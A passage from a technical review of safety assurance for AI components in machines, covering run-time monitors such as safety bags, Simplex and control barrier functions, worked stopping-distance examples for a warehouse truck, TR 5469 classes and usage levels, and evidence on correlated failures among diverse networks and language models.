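The monitor then compares the observations with the safety envelope, the set of states or outputs that it accepts as safe. For some equipment, a fixed limit on the output is enough, such as a maximum temperature setting for an oven. TR 5469 warns that such limits are usually unsuitable for equipment that responds with a delay. A truck moving at 4 m/s is still moving just after the network commands it to stop, so a check of the command alone would pass a truck that is about to crash. The envelope must therefore take the machine's state into account and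 contain only states from which the machine can still reach safety, which puts its edge well before the point of collision.

If the observations are within the envelope, the monitor passes the network's command through unchanged; otherwise it replaces the command or limits it to the nearest safe value. A careful designer also makes the monitor treat missing or late data as unsafe, since otherwise a broken sensor would disable the protection without anybody noticing.

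When the monitor intervenes, a fallback takes over. TR 5469 describes two kinds: a null action, such as switching off the power, and an alternative controller. An aircraft in flight needs an alternative controller that can take it somewhere safe. Engineers have to assure this controller as thoroughly as the monitor because the system's safety depends on both.

The whole cycle of measuring, computing, switching over and slowing down must fit into the process safety time, which is the time available before the hazardous event occurs. This may be minutes for a boiler or pressure vessel in a chemical plant, but it is only seconds for a moving vehicle, and braking takes most of them.

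Under TR 5469, developers should consider which faults each monitor should detect, how these faults show up at run time, how well the monitor performs compared with alternatives, and which intervention averts the hazard. The safety argument should include the answers and evidence for the monitor itself. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that checking and intervening add complexity and can introduce new hazards.

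### The safety bag and the ELEKTRA interlocking

IEC 61508 has recognised this arrangement for decades under the name safety bag. Its overview of techniques (IEC, 2000) describes a safety bag as an external monitor on an independent computer, written to a different specification from the main computer's. The monitor is meant to ensure that the main computer "performs safe, not necessarily correct, actions". It monitors the main computer continuously and keeps the system out of unsafe states. If the main computer is heading for a hazardous state, either computer may bring the system back to a safe one.

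A safety bag's separate specification is an advantage over N-version programming, in which all the teams work from the same one. According to the IEC, N-version programming does not avoid errors in interpreting the specification. A safety bag can catch a mistake in the main computer's specification because its own contains only safety rules. However, its hardware and software must meet the appropriate SIL. The safety bag was still in use when the IEC revised the overview in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the edition that Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues cite for the technique.

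The best-known application is ELEKTRA, an Austrian railway interlocking, a system that prevents signals and points from sending trains into each other's path. Its rules are explicit. For example, a signal may clear a train only if the points ahead are locked and no conflicting route is set. It also has an obvious safe state, in which the signals are red and the trains are stopped.

Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, report that development began in 1985 and produced a two-channel system with diverse designs, using triplication for availability. The first installation went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were running by the time of their paper. The SIL 4 rating that Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues give the system must come from a later assessment or a translation of older railway requirements, because the IEC published the first parts of IEC 61508 only in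 1998.

ELEKTRA is weaker evidence for monitored AI than the survey suggests, because its AI technology was in the safety bag, whereas the survey presents it as an AI program controlled by a safety bag. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a safety module that checks the system with a production system, a program made of if-then rules, which counted as AI at the time. The prototype was to have about 100 to 200 such rules. Peter Klein's 1991 paper on ELEKTRA also calls the safety bag an expert system. ELEKTRA shows that a monitor with explicit rules can protect a demanding railway application for years, but it provides no experience with monitoring a trained network.

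### Simplex and run-time assurance

The Simplex architecture comes closer to a monitored network because it assumes that the main controller is too complex to verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article on using simplicity to control complexity. A complex controller that performs well runs alongside one simple enough for engineers to verify. Decision logic passes on the complex controller's commands as long as the simple controller could still take over and recover the machine, and switches to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible.

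Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose flight controls combine a sophisticated normal controller with a secondary one based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. The architecture grew out of work on upgrading control software while it was running. An engineer could install an experimental controller, and if it misbehaved, the simple one would take over. Replacing a trained network every few weeks poses much the same problem as those upgrades.

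ASTM International has standardised the idea for aviation in ASTM F3269, with editions in 2017 and 2021. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe its reference architecture for run-time assurance, which bounds the behaviour of a "complex function" in an aircraft. A safety monitor checks whether the function is operating within established limits and, if it is not, activates a safe state or switches to a recovery control function. The complex function may be a neural network, but the architecture works the same way for any software that is too complex to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2017 edition as an industry guideline that endorses conventional guards.

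The three designs differ mainly in their fallback. A safety bag can block an action when standing still is safe, as it is for a train. Simplex and F3269 are for machines that must keep operating, so they need a recovery controller and an envelope that matches what that controller can do.

### A speed monitor in numbers

The warehouse truck shows how small the safety argument can be. Suppose a trained network sets the truck's acceleration, up to 1 m/s². Ten times a second, a monitor reads the truck's speed from wheel sensors and the distance to the nearest obstacle from a laser scanner. The brakes guarantee a deceleration of at least 2 m/s² with a full load, and they take effect within 0.4 seconds of the scan that triggers them.

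The monitor has to allow for the worst command the network could give. If it accepts a scan, the network may accelerate at the maximum until the next one 0.1 seconds later, and for another 0.4 seconds until the brakes take effect. The required gap is therefore

D(v) = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) + m

where v is the current speed, T is the total delay of 0.5 s, a is the maximum acceleration, b is the guaranteed deceleration and m is a margin of 0.3 m for measurement errors. The first two terms give the distance the truck covers before the brakes take effect, and the third gives the braking distance from the speed it has reached by then.

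| Speed | Before the brakes take effect | Braking | Margin | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.63 m | 0.56 m | 0.30 m | 1.49 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.13 m | 1.56 m | 0.30 m | 2.99 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.63 m | 3.06 m | 0.30 m | 4.99 m |
| 4 m/s | 2.13 m | 5.06 m | 0.30 m | 7.49 m |

Suppose the network fails to react to a pallet and holds its speed at 4 m/s. At one scan the gap is 7.8 m, which is more than 7.49 m, so the monitor lets the command through. At the next scan the gap is 7.4 m, and the monitor triggers the brakes. The truck rolls another 1.6 m before they take effect and needs 4 m to stop, so it stops 1.8 m from the pallet, 2.4 seconds after the second scan. If the network had accelerated at the maximum after the first scan, the truck would have stopped about 0.6 m from the pallet.

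The proof covers every possible network. Whenever the monitor accepts a scan, the formula guarantees that the truck can still brake in time at the next scan. When the monitor rejects a scan, it starts braking, which the previous check guaranteed would be in time. The developers can replace the network without changing the proof, provided that the truck's maximum acceleration stays the same and the network cannot bypass the monitor.

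The proof depends on the physical assumptions. If oil on the floor halves the deceleration, the truck needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s and hits the pallet at about 2.1 m/s. The formula also treats the obstacle as stationary. A person walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s covers 4.4 m in the 2.75 seconds it takes to stop, so the required gap grows to 11.9 m. The monitor cannot protect someone who steps out from behind a rack two metres ahead unless a lower speed limit applies near the rack. But a safety engineer can check these assumptions by ordinary means, such as measuring the floor's friction, looking up walking speeds and inspecting the racks.

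### Control barrier functions

The monitor above does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function intervenes more gently, tightening its limits on the network's commands as the machine approaches the edge of the envelope.

The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside. The command is u, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command. The monitor permits only commands that satisfy

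ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

where γ is a positive constant. (The general definition replaces γh with any suitable function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero.) The inequality limits how fast the machine may use up its remaining margin. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, so it may not fall at all. A machine that starts inside and always obeys the inequality therefore stays inside. For h to count as a control barrier function, at least one available command must satisfy the inequality in every state inside the envelope.

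For the truck, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2b) − m, the gap d that would be left after braking, less the margin. If the obstacle is stationary, d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, which is the commanded acceleration. This gives ḣ = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the monitor allows:

u ≤ −b + γbh/v

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 4 m/s, the limits are:

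| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 m | 8 m | 2 m/s² | None, since the maximum is 1 m/s² |
| 10.3 m | 6 m | 1 m/s² | None |
| 8.3 m | 4 m | 0 | It may not speed up |
| 6.3 m | 2 m | −1 m/s² | It must brake at half force or more |
| 4.3 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | It must brake fully |

Full braking makes ḣ exactly zero, which satisfies the inequality, so the truck always has a permitted command. If the network outputs a forbidden command, the monitor can substitute the nearest permitted one; otherwise, the network stays in control. The figures do not include the 0.5-second delay, and a real design would have to enlarge the required gap to cover it.

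TR 5469 treats barrier functions as a way to place minimal limits on AI in machines with dynamics, but notes that the resulting sets are typically conservative because they do not actively steer the machine back towards safer regions. It therefore suggests using the barrier function as a detector that switches in a conventional stabilising controller. This arrangement is close to Simplex, with the barrier function as the decision logic. If the limits are too tight, the network may end up imitating the limiter and lose its benefit.

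### Layers of protection

Designers can make crude interventions rarer, and so easier to accept, by adding a layer. Bloomfield and Rushby take this pattern from nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if the plant begins to leave its safe range, and a shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. The limitation system reduces how often the shutdown system has to act, which matters because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. The limitation system does not have to meet the overall safety target.

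Their version for AI puts a safety-focused layer, which may use AI itself, between the main network and the conventional guard. For example, the main network of a self-driving car might classify an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The conventional guard would detect only an unidentified obstruction and brake hard when the car got close. The intermediate layer would also treat the object as an obstruction, but early enough for the car to change lanes. The safety argument takes little or no credit for this layer, so an error in it reduces comfort and availability but not safety, as long as the conventional guard works and covers the hazard.

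In these architectures, the main network also has to account for the guard's behaviour. It may have to avoid a manoeuvre that it has correctly calculated to be safe, because the manoeuvre would trigger the emergency brake. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues add that frequent false alarms can create new hazards elsewhere, such as when one safety function causes errors in others.

The same run-time checks can provide evidence about the network. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which track lesser claims that support the critical one. If the critical claim is that a car will not hit pedestrians, a lesser claim might be that it stays at least one metre away from them. Frequent violations in one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest a fault in the design or in the safety argument. In the warehouse, engineers could tell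 within days from a log of the monitor's interventions whether a retrained network is worse than the old one.

### Does the monitor change the class or the usage level?

A developer who adds a monitor has to describe the AI component's new status. TR 5469 allows more than one description, and the choice determines how much more work the network needs.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues treat the change as a move from Class III to Class II. The published text gives this reading some support, because the additional methods it offers for Class II include monitors. If the network stays inside the safety function, at usage level A1, it then needs a tailored set of requirements. Developers must still choose properties, methods and acceptance criteria for data, training and operation, and the monitor is only one of the methods.

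The survey also claims that the safety bag becomes the safety function, which doesn't fit this reading well. If it does, the network is no longer part of the safety function, and that changes its usage level. The class grades how well the technology satisfies the required properties, and adding an external monitor doesn't change the network's weights.

On the usage-level reading, the network in the warehouse truck drops from level A1 to C if it can still affect the safety function indirectly, or to D if it cannot. The network's class stops mattering only at level D, so a monitor that lowers a Class III network just to level C does not solve the developer's problem.

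| Status of the AI component | When it applies | Work left on the component |
|---|---|---|
| Level A1, Class II | It still performs part of the safety function, with the monitor as one complementary method | A full set of tailored requirements; no learning in service |
| Level C, Class II | The monitor is the safety function, but the component affects how often it has to act | Tailored requirements, mainly about the number of demands; no learning in service |
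| Level C, Class III | As above, but no known method can show that the number of demands is acceptable | None that would be sufficient |
| Level D, any class | The monitor is the safety function and the component cannot affect it | Proof of segregation; learning in service is possible |

The two readings can be reconciled because TR 5469 has developers select the required properties for each application. A network that has to recognise every person in front of the truck may be Class III because nobody knows how to demonstrate that it does. If a monitor with its own laser scanner is added, the same network may only have to avoid triggering the brakes more than, say, once a week. Developers can demonstrate this with a few months of logged operation, although they would have to do so again at a site with very different traffic. The network then has all the properties the application requires,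 so it can reasonably be described as Class II. On this view, the monitor first lowers the usage level, and the class can improve as a result.

How freely developers can replace the network also depends on the level. At level C, a new version needs fresh evidence of how often it will require the monitor to act, because a monitor that has to act a hundred times as often will also fail a hundred times as often. The argument about stopping distance does not change. At level D, the developers need no new evidence about the network.

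To claim level D for the truck, the developers could design the monitor as if it had to act continuously, using the SIL bands for dangerous failures per hour, so that the number of demands would no longer matter. They would also have to rule out every other influence of the network on the monitor, including a shared computer, a shared power supply and the brakes. A network that brakes hard at every corner heats and wears the brakes that the monitor relies on, and they may then no longer provide the guaranteed 2 m/s². Unless the truck has separate emergency brakes, or the monitor measures the deceleration and adjusts the required gap, level C is the more defensible claim.

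## Whether diverse networks fail on the same inputs

The built-in route depends on the channels failing on different inputs. The formula m² for a one-out-of-two pair assumes that the channels fail independently. If F_A is the set of inputs on which network A fails and F_B the set on which network B fails, the pair fails with probability P(F_A ∩ F_B), the chance that an input lies in both sets. For two networks that each miss 1% of people, this probability can be anything from zero to 1%. Engineers need a reason to expect the 0.01% that independence would give.

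### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what to expect when separate teams write programs to the same requirements. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible teams whose program would fail on x. It measures how difficult the input is. A customer picks two teams at random, and neither influences the other. On a given input x, their programs then fail together with probability θ(x)². In service the inputs vary, so the overall probability is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs as they occur:

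P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so (E[θ])² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and two independently built programs will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts.

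When one program fails on an input, that input is more likely to be difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

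A 1% difference would hardly matter, but difficulty usually varies much more than this. Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with a failure probability of 0.001 for each version, and that 1% are hard, with a probability of 0.5. The average failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

and its square is about 0.000036. The true probability of a joint failure is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

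which is about 70 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs. When one version fails, the other fails with it 42% of the time.

Majority voting gains even less here. A two-out-of-three group fails on 0.50% of inputs, compared with 0.60% for a single version and 0.01% under independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls the share of the expected gain that voting achieves "redundancy effectiveness", which is 17% in this example. Adding a fourth and fifth version would not help, because on a hard input the majority is wrong half the time however many versions vote. If the hard inputs defeated 60% of versions, more voters would make the result worse. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting is at least as good as a single version on average if no input defeats more than half of the possible versions.

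The derivation applies to networks as well as programs. For networks, θ(x) is the proportion of the networks a development process could produce that would fail on x. If the teams start from the same pre-trained network, however, their networks are not independent picks and can share more errors than the formula predicts.

The result is also an average over all the pairs a customer might receive. One pair may share no failures, and another may fail on exactly the same inputs.

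### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability of a joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

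The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard for each method, with the same failure probabilities as before, but that the two sets of hard inputs only partly overlap.

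| Share of hard inputs in common | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All | 2,501 |
| Half | 1,256 |
| One in ten | 260 |
| One in a hundred | 36 |
| None | 11 |

Multiplying the failure rates of the two channels gives a joint failure rate of 36 per million. In this example, that assumes only one in a hundred of the inputs that are hard for one channel is also hard for the other.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, see no way to justify a negative covariance in a real application. Researchers did measure one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. For methods that produce equally reliable versions, Littlewood et al. consider the Eckhardt and Lee result the pessimistic extreme, since two different methods will hardly ever have exactly the same difficulties.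 They also warn against choosing a method only because it is different. If method B is very different from A but much less reliable, a pair with one version from each can be worse than two versions from A.

With two-out-of-three voting, using different methods can make a system less reliable, even when the methods are equally reliable. Suppose three groups of inputs each make up 0.5% of the total. Method A always fails on groups 1 and 2, method B on groups 2 and 3, and method C on groups 3 and 1. Each method fails on 1% of inputs, but two of the three methods fail on each group, so the vote is wrong on 1.5%. With three versions from method A, the vote would be wrong on 1%. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods in two-out-of-three systems, but they showed that in one-out-of-n systems a developer should spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available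 methods.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence, reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, came a year after Eckhardt and Lee's paper. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately from the same specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had passed several million tests.

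The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. The published test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 joint failures if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that, because the observed count was 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

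Their table of shared failures shows that pairs with one program from each university failed together in about 11 of the million cases on average, some 30 times more often than if their failures were independent. The pairs varied widely. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed in all of them, so a one-out-of-two pair of these programs would have been no safer than the Virginia program alone. But of the 90 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed together.

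The shared faults came from the problem itself. Several programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true at limited precision. In a questionnaire, the programmers also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest, as one would expect from a difficulty function.

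Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other programs, and their participants were students writing at most about 1,000 lines. They also say it does not show that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the two-out-of-three systems that could be built from the 27 programs were on average about ten times more reliable than the single programs. The average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, so the average system would have failed in around 70, compared with about one if the programs had failed independently. In another experiment they cite, programmers working to commercial standards built a two-version system that masked about 70% of its main version's failures.

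*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Hatton with showing that several versions can bring useful gains even when their failures are not independent, which is the strongest reply to the critics of diversity. However, the gain is useful to a safety engineer only if somebody can quantify it for the particular system, and some of the two-out-of-three systems in the experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

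### Shared errors in image networks

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) tested simple redundancy on networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Two of the networks were fully connected, the simplest design, and three were convolutional, a design that looks for local patterns in an image. Networks of the same design differed only in how coarsely they rounded their weights and internal signals. A voter accepted a digit when two networks agreed and otherwise reported that it was undecided.

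The published rates make it possible to work out how many of the 10,000 images both networks misread.

| Pair | Errors of each | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Both wrong with the same digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 160 and 151 | 126 | 2.4 | 112 |
| Two convolutional | 42 and 49 | 24 | 0.2 | 21 |
| One of each | 160 and 42 | 25 | 0.7 | 19 |

All three pairs shared far more errors than they would have if the networks failed independently. The last column matters most for safety, because the voter cannot detect an error when both networks report the same wrong digit. Adding the second convolutional network still halved the undetected errors, from 42 to 21, but left 46 images undecided.

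It is less clear whether a different architecture helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and measures overlap as the share in which both give the same wrong answer. On that measure, the overlap is 61% for the two fully connected networks, 31% for the two convolutional ones and 11% for the mixed pair. But the mixed pair has almost as many undetected errors as the two convolutional networks, 19 compared with 21. Its percentage is low mainly because the fully connected network makes many extra errors of its own, which also leave 158 images undecided. Engineers who select channels by a diversity measure can therefore end up with a weak channel that causes more stoppages but adds little safety.

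Both networks misclassified about 25 of the same images in every pair that included a convolutional network. These seem to be a small core of hard inputs, perhaps digits that people also find difficult to read. MNIST is a very easy task, and images from a factory camera will be difficult in more varied ways.

A driving scene contains many objects, so the measured overlap depends on what the engineers count. Nagao and Machida give the example of two detectors and a picture with three objects: a person that both find, a bike that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. Counted picture by picture, both detectors have failed and their errors overlap completely. If the engineers count objects instead, both detectors miss only one of the three, and a suitable voting rule could still report the person and the bike. Nagao and Machida also point out that a high share of objects that every network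 gets right can mean the networks are too alike for redundancy to help. They look for combinations in which at least one network is nearly always right but all the networks are right together less often. However, a weak network also lowers the share of objects that all the networks get right, as the fully connected one did with the digits.

### Shared errors in language models

Language models are unlikely to be used as channels in a robot cell, but public leaderboards record many models' answers to the same questions, which can be used to test on a large scale whether models from different companies make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two leaderboards based on multiple-choice exam questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

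| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These figures show how often a check that only compares the two models' answers would miss the error when both are wrong. They are not joint failure rates, because they leave out how often both models are wrong.

The more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues mention a separate study by Goel and colleagues that also found more similar mistakes among more capable models. This is a problem for built-in redundancy and diversity, because developers will want accurate channels. The errors may agree more because better models get the easy questions right, so the questions they miss are mostly ones with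 a tempting wrong answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one. Weak models alone cannot explain the shortfall, since a majority vote of 15 independent models, each right only 70% of the time, would reach about 95% accuracy.

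Weighting votes by confidence doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on the same six questions, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident in it. The comparison between the two families rests on only 12 shared errors and is not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence at most.

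### Which differences reduce the overlap

The experiments support only a rough ranking of the sources of diversity. Kim and colleagues estimated that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. For otherwise average models that differed in both, the agreement was still about 40%, three times the chance level. On HELM, coming from the same company added only about 2 points. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often.

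Using different teams did not prevent shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. The teams shared a specification, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* notes that Bishop identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important source of common faults. For networks, the labelling rules play a similar role. If annotators follow a rule to ignore people who are more than half hidden, every network trained on their labels will learn to ignore those people, whatever its architecture. Differences in labels and training data therefore seem more promising than differences in architecture, but the measurements above do not isolate their effect.

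Doran and Reif trained identical convolutional networks on separate halves of the MNIST data. In one pair, the networks reached 99.42% and 99.56% accuracy, and adding their outputs gave 99.57%, about the same as a single network trained on all the images (99.58%). Doran and Reif did not publish how much the errors overlapped for these pairs. Splitting a fixed amount of data makes each network weaker, and here combining the outputs only just made up for that.

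Changing the input can also make failures less likely to coincide. Doran and Reif rotated the 11 images of the digit 8 that one network had misread. The network read each image correctly at some angle, and it read 10 of the 11 correctly at about 340 degrees. This suggests that a slightly different view of the same scene, such as from a second camera or a moment later, may avoid some errors. The effect depends heavily on the fault. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment that gave some of Knight and Leveson's programs a slightly altered input after a failure, and the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%.

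Networks that use different kinds of sensors should fail together less often than different networks on the same camera, because what is hard to detect depends on the sensor. Glare makes a scene hard for every camera network and has no effect on a lidar network, so the covariance from glare is close to zero. This advantage only applies to difficulties that come from the measurement. A person lying on the floor behind a pallet is invisible to a camera and a lidar mounted side by side. If both networks learned from recordings in which everybody was standing, they may both fail on someone who is crouching. None of the experiments above paired a camera with a lidar. Nagao and Machida varied the position of the cameras but not the kind of sensor.

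Littlewood and colleagues reach the same conclusion for conventional protection systems whose channels measure different physical quantities. The usual argument for this design is that it separates physical failures of sensors and actuators. They argue that this reasoning does not extend to design faults in the processing, and that anyone who claims those faults are weakly correlated needs positive evidence. A trained network consists entirely of processing, so a safety argument based on camera and lidar channels needs a measurement of their joint errors.

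### Whether simulation can rule out shared failures

The text of TR 5469 that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted suggests that developers demonstrate "through simulation the absence of common cause failures between redundant networks". Simulation is useful for this because the position of every person is known, so developers can count the cases in which all the networks are wrong. They cannot do this without known correct answers. Knight and Leveson criticised engineers who accepted a result as correct whenever two versions agreed, since shared errors pass such a test. For the same reason, a record of disagreements collected in service omits the errors that all the channels made together.

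Engineers can also use simulation to bound the joint failure rate without assuming independence, because they test the pair as a whole. If the pair passes n independent test cases without a joint failure, they can be 99% confident that the joint failure rate is below about 4.6/n. Littlewood and colleagues give the corresponding figures for any protection system as about 4,600 failure-free demands for 10⁻³ and 46,000 for 10⁻⁴. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. A simulator can generate 46,000 scenes fairly easily, but each must be a new situation, because ten pictures of the same worker taken within a second are hardly independent.

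The bound holds only for inputs like those simulated, and the joint failure rate depends on the mix of inputs far more than a single network's failure rate does. In the worked example, the hard 1% of inputs produces 99.96% of the joint failures. If the simulator produces hard inputs only a tenth as often as the factory does, the estimated joint failure rate falls from 0.0025 to 0.00025. If it produces none, the estimate is 0.000001, 2,500 times too low, while the estimate for a single network is too low by only a factor of six.

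Developers can reduce this problem by simulating more hard cases. TR 5469 similarly suggests raising the share of rare events with serious consequences in the test data, in proportion to their risk. The engineers could simulate 5,000 scenes of people crouching, half hidden or dressed in unusual colours, measure how often all the channels miss the person, and multiply the result by how often such scenes occur on site. This gives a much more precise estimate, but only for the cases that somebody has thought of. If the hidden difficulty is white overalls and nobody has included them, the test will not find it.

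The simulator can itself be a common cause of failure. Networks trained on pictures from the same simulator may all rely on some regularity that real pictures lack, such as unnaturally clean edges around people. They would then perform well in simulation and fail together in the factory, so some of the tests have to use real recordings that were not used in training. These recordings also help to check how often the hard cases occur.

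Simulation can support a claim that two channels fail together less often than a stated rate under stated conditions, but it cannot show that common-cause failures are absent.

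## Whether a monitor can tell when the AI component is wrong

A diverse monitor's usefulness is limited by its coverage, the share of the AI component's dangerous errors that it catches in time. Engineers can justify a coverage claim most easily when they can define safety in terms of measured quantities. The monitor on the warehouse truck reads speed from wheel sensors and distance from its own laser scanner, so it works the same way whatever mistake the network has made. A monitor that checks a pressure limit on a vessel or a temperature limit on an oven has the same advantage.

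The argument fails when the monitor relies on the AI component for information about the surroundings. For example, if a shuttle bus's monitor gets the positions of pedestrians from the AI component, it has no position to check when the component misses someone.

### Checking actions against a faulty picture

Bloomfield and Rushby split a system's model of the world into a domain model, which describes how things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times, and a local model, which describes what is currently around the system. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and verify it, but in a self-driving car the local model usually comes from trained networks. They write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model", and they call a system "unassuredly guarded" if its guard depends on AI in this way. Some published safety layers for cars, such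 as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, check only the actions and rely on the same local model as the main system, so they cannot protect a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that assuring the perception itself is not yet feasible. Much of the research aims to guarantee that small changes to a picture do not change a detector's answer, but a detector with that guarantee can still be wrong. Combining sensors does not solve the problem either. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. Carmakers now use better fusion methods, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby nobody knows how to assure them.

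Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that a simple guard with conventional sensors avoids the problem. In their examples, a car can avoid collisions using lidar or radar and rule-based logic, and can keep its lane by following a cable buried in the road. Bloomfield and Rushby are less sure. They cite a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers, and tests in which current automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They also give the opposing view, that the cause of an emergency hardly matters in the last second because the car can only brake or swerve.

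Engineers therefore have to choose between guards that they can assure but that may intervene too crudely, and guards that act earlier and more gently but rely on AI for perception. The choice is easy in a warehouse, where hard braking is a nuisance, but not on a public road. Most research on perception monitors aims to make the AI-based guards trustworthy.

### How monitors for perception work

TR 5469 lists four points for developing monitors, and the hardest for perception is how the AI component's faults show up at run time. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for lidar detectors, calls missed objects a silent failure because the planning software receives no sign that anything is missing.

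**Operating conditions.** The simplest monitor checks whether the system is being used as intended. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. Engineers can verify such rules with conventional methods, but the rules do not catch errors the network makes on a normal approach.

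**Out-of-distribution detection.** An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues used one that measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in every training picture, fits a distribution to each property, and rejects any new picture with an extreme value. More elaborate versions train a second network to compress and rebuild the training pictures, and treat a badly rebuilt picture as unfamiliar. These monitors suit changes in the world after training. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which are absent from many data sets, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. But a worker in white overalls hardly changes the brightness of a whole picture, so a simple monitor would accept the picture.

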